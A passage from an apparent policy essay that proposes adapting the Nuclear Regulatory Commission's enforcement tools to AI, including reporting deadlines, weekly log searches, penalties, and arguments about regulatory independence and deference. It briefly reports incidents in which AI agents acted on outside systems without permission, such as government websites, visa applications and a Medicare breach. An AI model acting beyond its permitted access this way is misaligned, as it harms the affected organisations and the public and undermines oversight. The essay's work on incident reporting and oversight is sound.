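The licensee would have five days to ask a judge to set aside the order's immediate effect, and the judge would have five more to decide. As at the NRC, the agency would have to persuade the judge that the evidence was adequate, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The judge would need access to technical experts who worked for neither side.

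### When the reporting clock should start

OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency affected, about the Medicare incident on September 10, exactly 12 weeks after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

A 24-hour deadline might not have fixed this, because its effect depends on when the 24 hours begin. If they begin with the incident, a company can miss the deadline before it knows anything has happened. If they begin when the company finds out, it can avoid having to report by not checking its logs.

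Much of the delay in reporting an incident can come before the company discovers it, as the Anthropic cases show. Anthropic found the government website incidents in late September and told the State Department about two weeks later, on October 8, but one of the visa applications dated from May.

A license should therefore require the company to search its logs every week and to report within 24 hours of having good reason to believe that an agent acted on an outside system without permission. An automated flag alone should not start the 24-hour period, because reporting every flag would overwhelm the agency with false alarms. When Anthropic ran its wide search, it flagged 9.2 million transcripts but found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about.

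Penalties should encourage companies to look for incidents. A company that finds an accidental incident in its weekly search and reports it on time should normally pay no fine, much as the NRC gives licensees credit for finding their own violations. Skipping the search or reporting late should bring a fine even if the incident did little harm.

The government also has to be ready to receive the report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. The NRC's operations center is open around the clock, and under 10 CFR 50.72 reactor operators must notify it of the most urgent events within an hour. An AI agency would need a similar center, with staff who could contact the affected organization.

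### The debate over nuclear regulation as a model

Few people seem to have examined the NRC's enforcement tools as a model for AI. Most published arguments are about licensing in general or the history of nuclear power.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that governments consider licensing frontier models and giving supervisors enforcement powers. By contrast, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that excessive precaution had held back nuclear power and that slowing AI would lead to deaths.

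Guerra and Khlaaf worry about the reverse influence, in which AI weakens nuclear regulation. They argue that the US government is using a supposed AI arms race to discard safety standards that survived the real arms race of the Cold War. They have several specific objections:

- A February 2025 executive order gave the White House budget office oversight of the rules made by independent agencies, including the NRC.
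- Executive Order 14300 set an 18-month limit for deciding on new reactors, even if a design has no safety record.
- The same order called the NRC's model of radiation risk unscientific without offering a scientifically supported replacement. The model assumes that any dose carries some risk.
- It also told the NRC to consult the defense and energy departments on radiation limits. Guerra and Khlaaf think both want to speed up AI and may lack the expertise.
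- The Energy Department created a pilot program for reactors that don't need an NRC license.

In *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*, the AI Now Institute urges federal policymakers to restore the agency's autonomy.

The deadline is the least convincing of these objections, because it is dangerous only if staff feel unable to refuse an application with an incomplete safety case. The loss of independence is more serious, and it would matter even more for AI. If competition with China justifies loosening the rules for reactors that power data centers, officials will also use it to justify loosening conditions on the models. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders and published reasons for every relaxed condition would offer some protection, though a president could still apply pressure in other ways.

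### Did the NRC stifle its industry?

Executive Order 14300 makes this case with construction figures. Companies completed 133 of the reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. If AI regulation had a similar effect, the public could lose medical and scientific advances without knowing it.

The usual reply is that the NRC was only one cause. Construction costs and interest rates rose, electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and natural gas later became cheap. The figures can't separate these causes from regulation.

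They also concern permission to build new reactors, while the tools discussed here apply to companies that already have a license. A confirmatory action letter is less restrictive than revoking a license because the company can keep operating while it deals with the problem. Still, the objection is a good reason not to hold a long hearing before every model release. An agency could license the developer once, set firm deadlines for its own decisions, and save its slower procedures for companies that have had serious failures.

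### Did the NRC defer to its industry?

Critics on the other side can point to Davis-Besse, where the NRC dropped its draft shutdown order, and to the GAO's 1997 finding that the agency relied heavily on operators' assurances.

The NRC could be tough when it had good evidence, as at Peach Bottom and during the long Davis-Besse shutdown. It deferred to companies most when they controlled the evidence and a shutdown was expensive.

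Both conditions would be common in AI. Developers hold the logs, understand the models better than any official, and can hire the agency's best staff at much higher pay. Deference is therefore the bigger danger for license conditions imposed after a failure. Giving the agency direct access to logs would help. It would also help to require the agency to publish its reasons within 30 days when, as at Davis-Besse, staff draft an order and the agency decides not to issue it.
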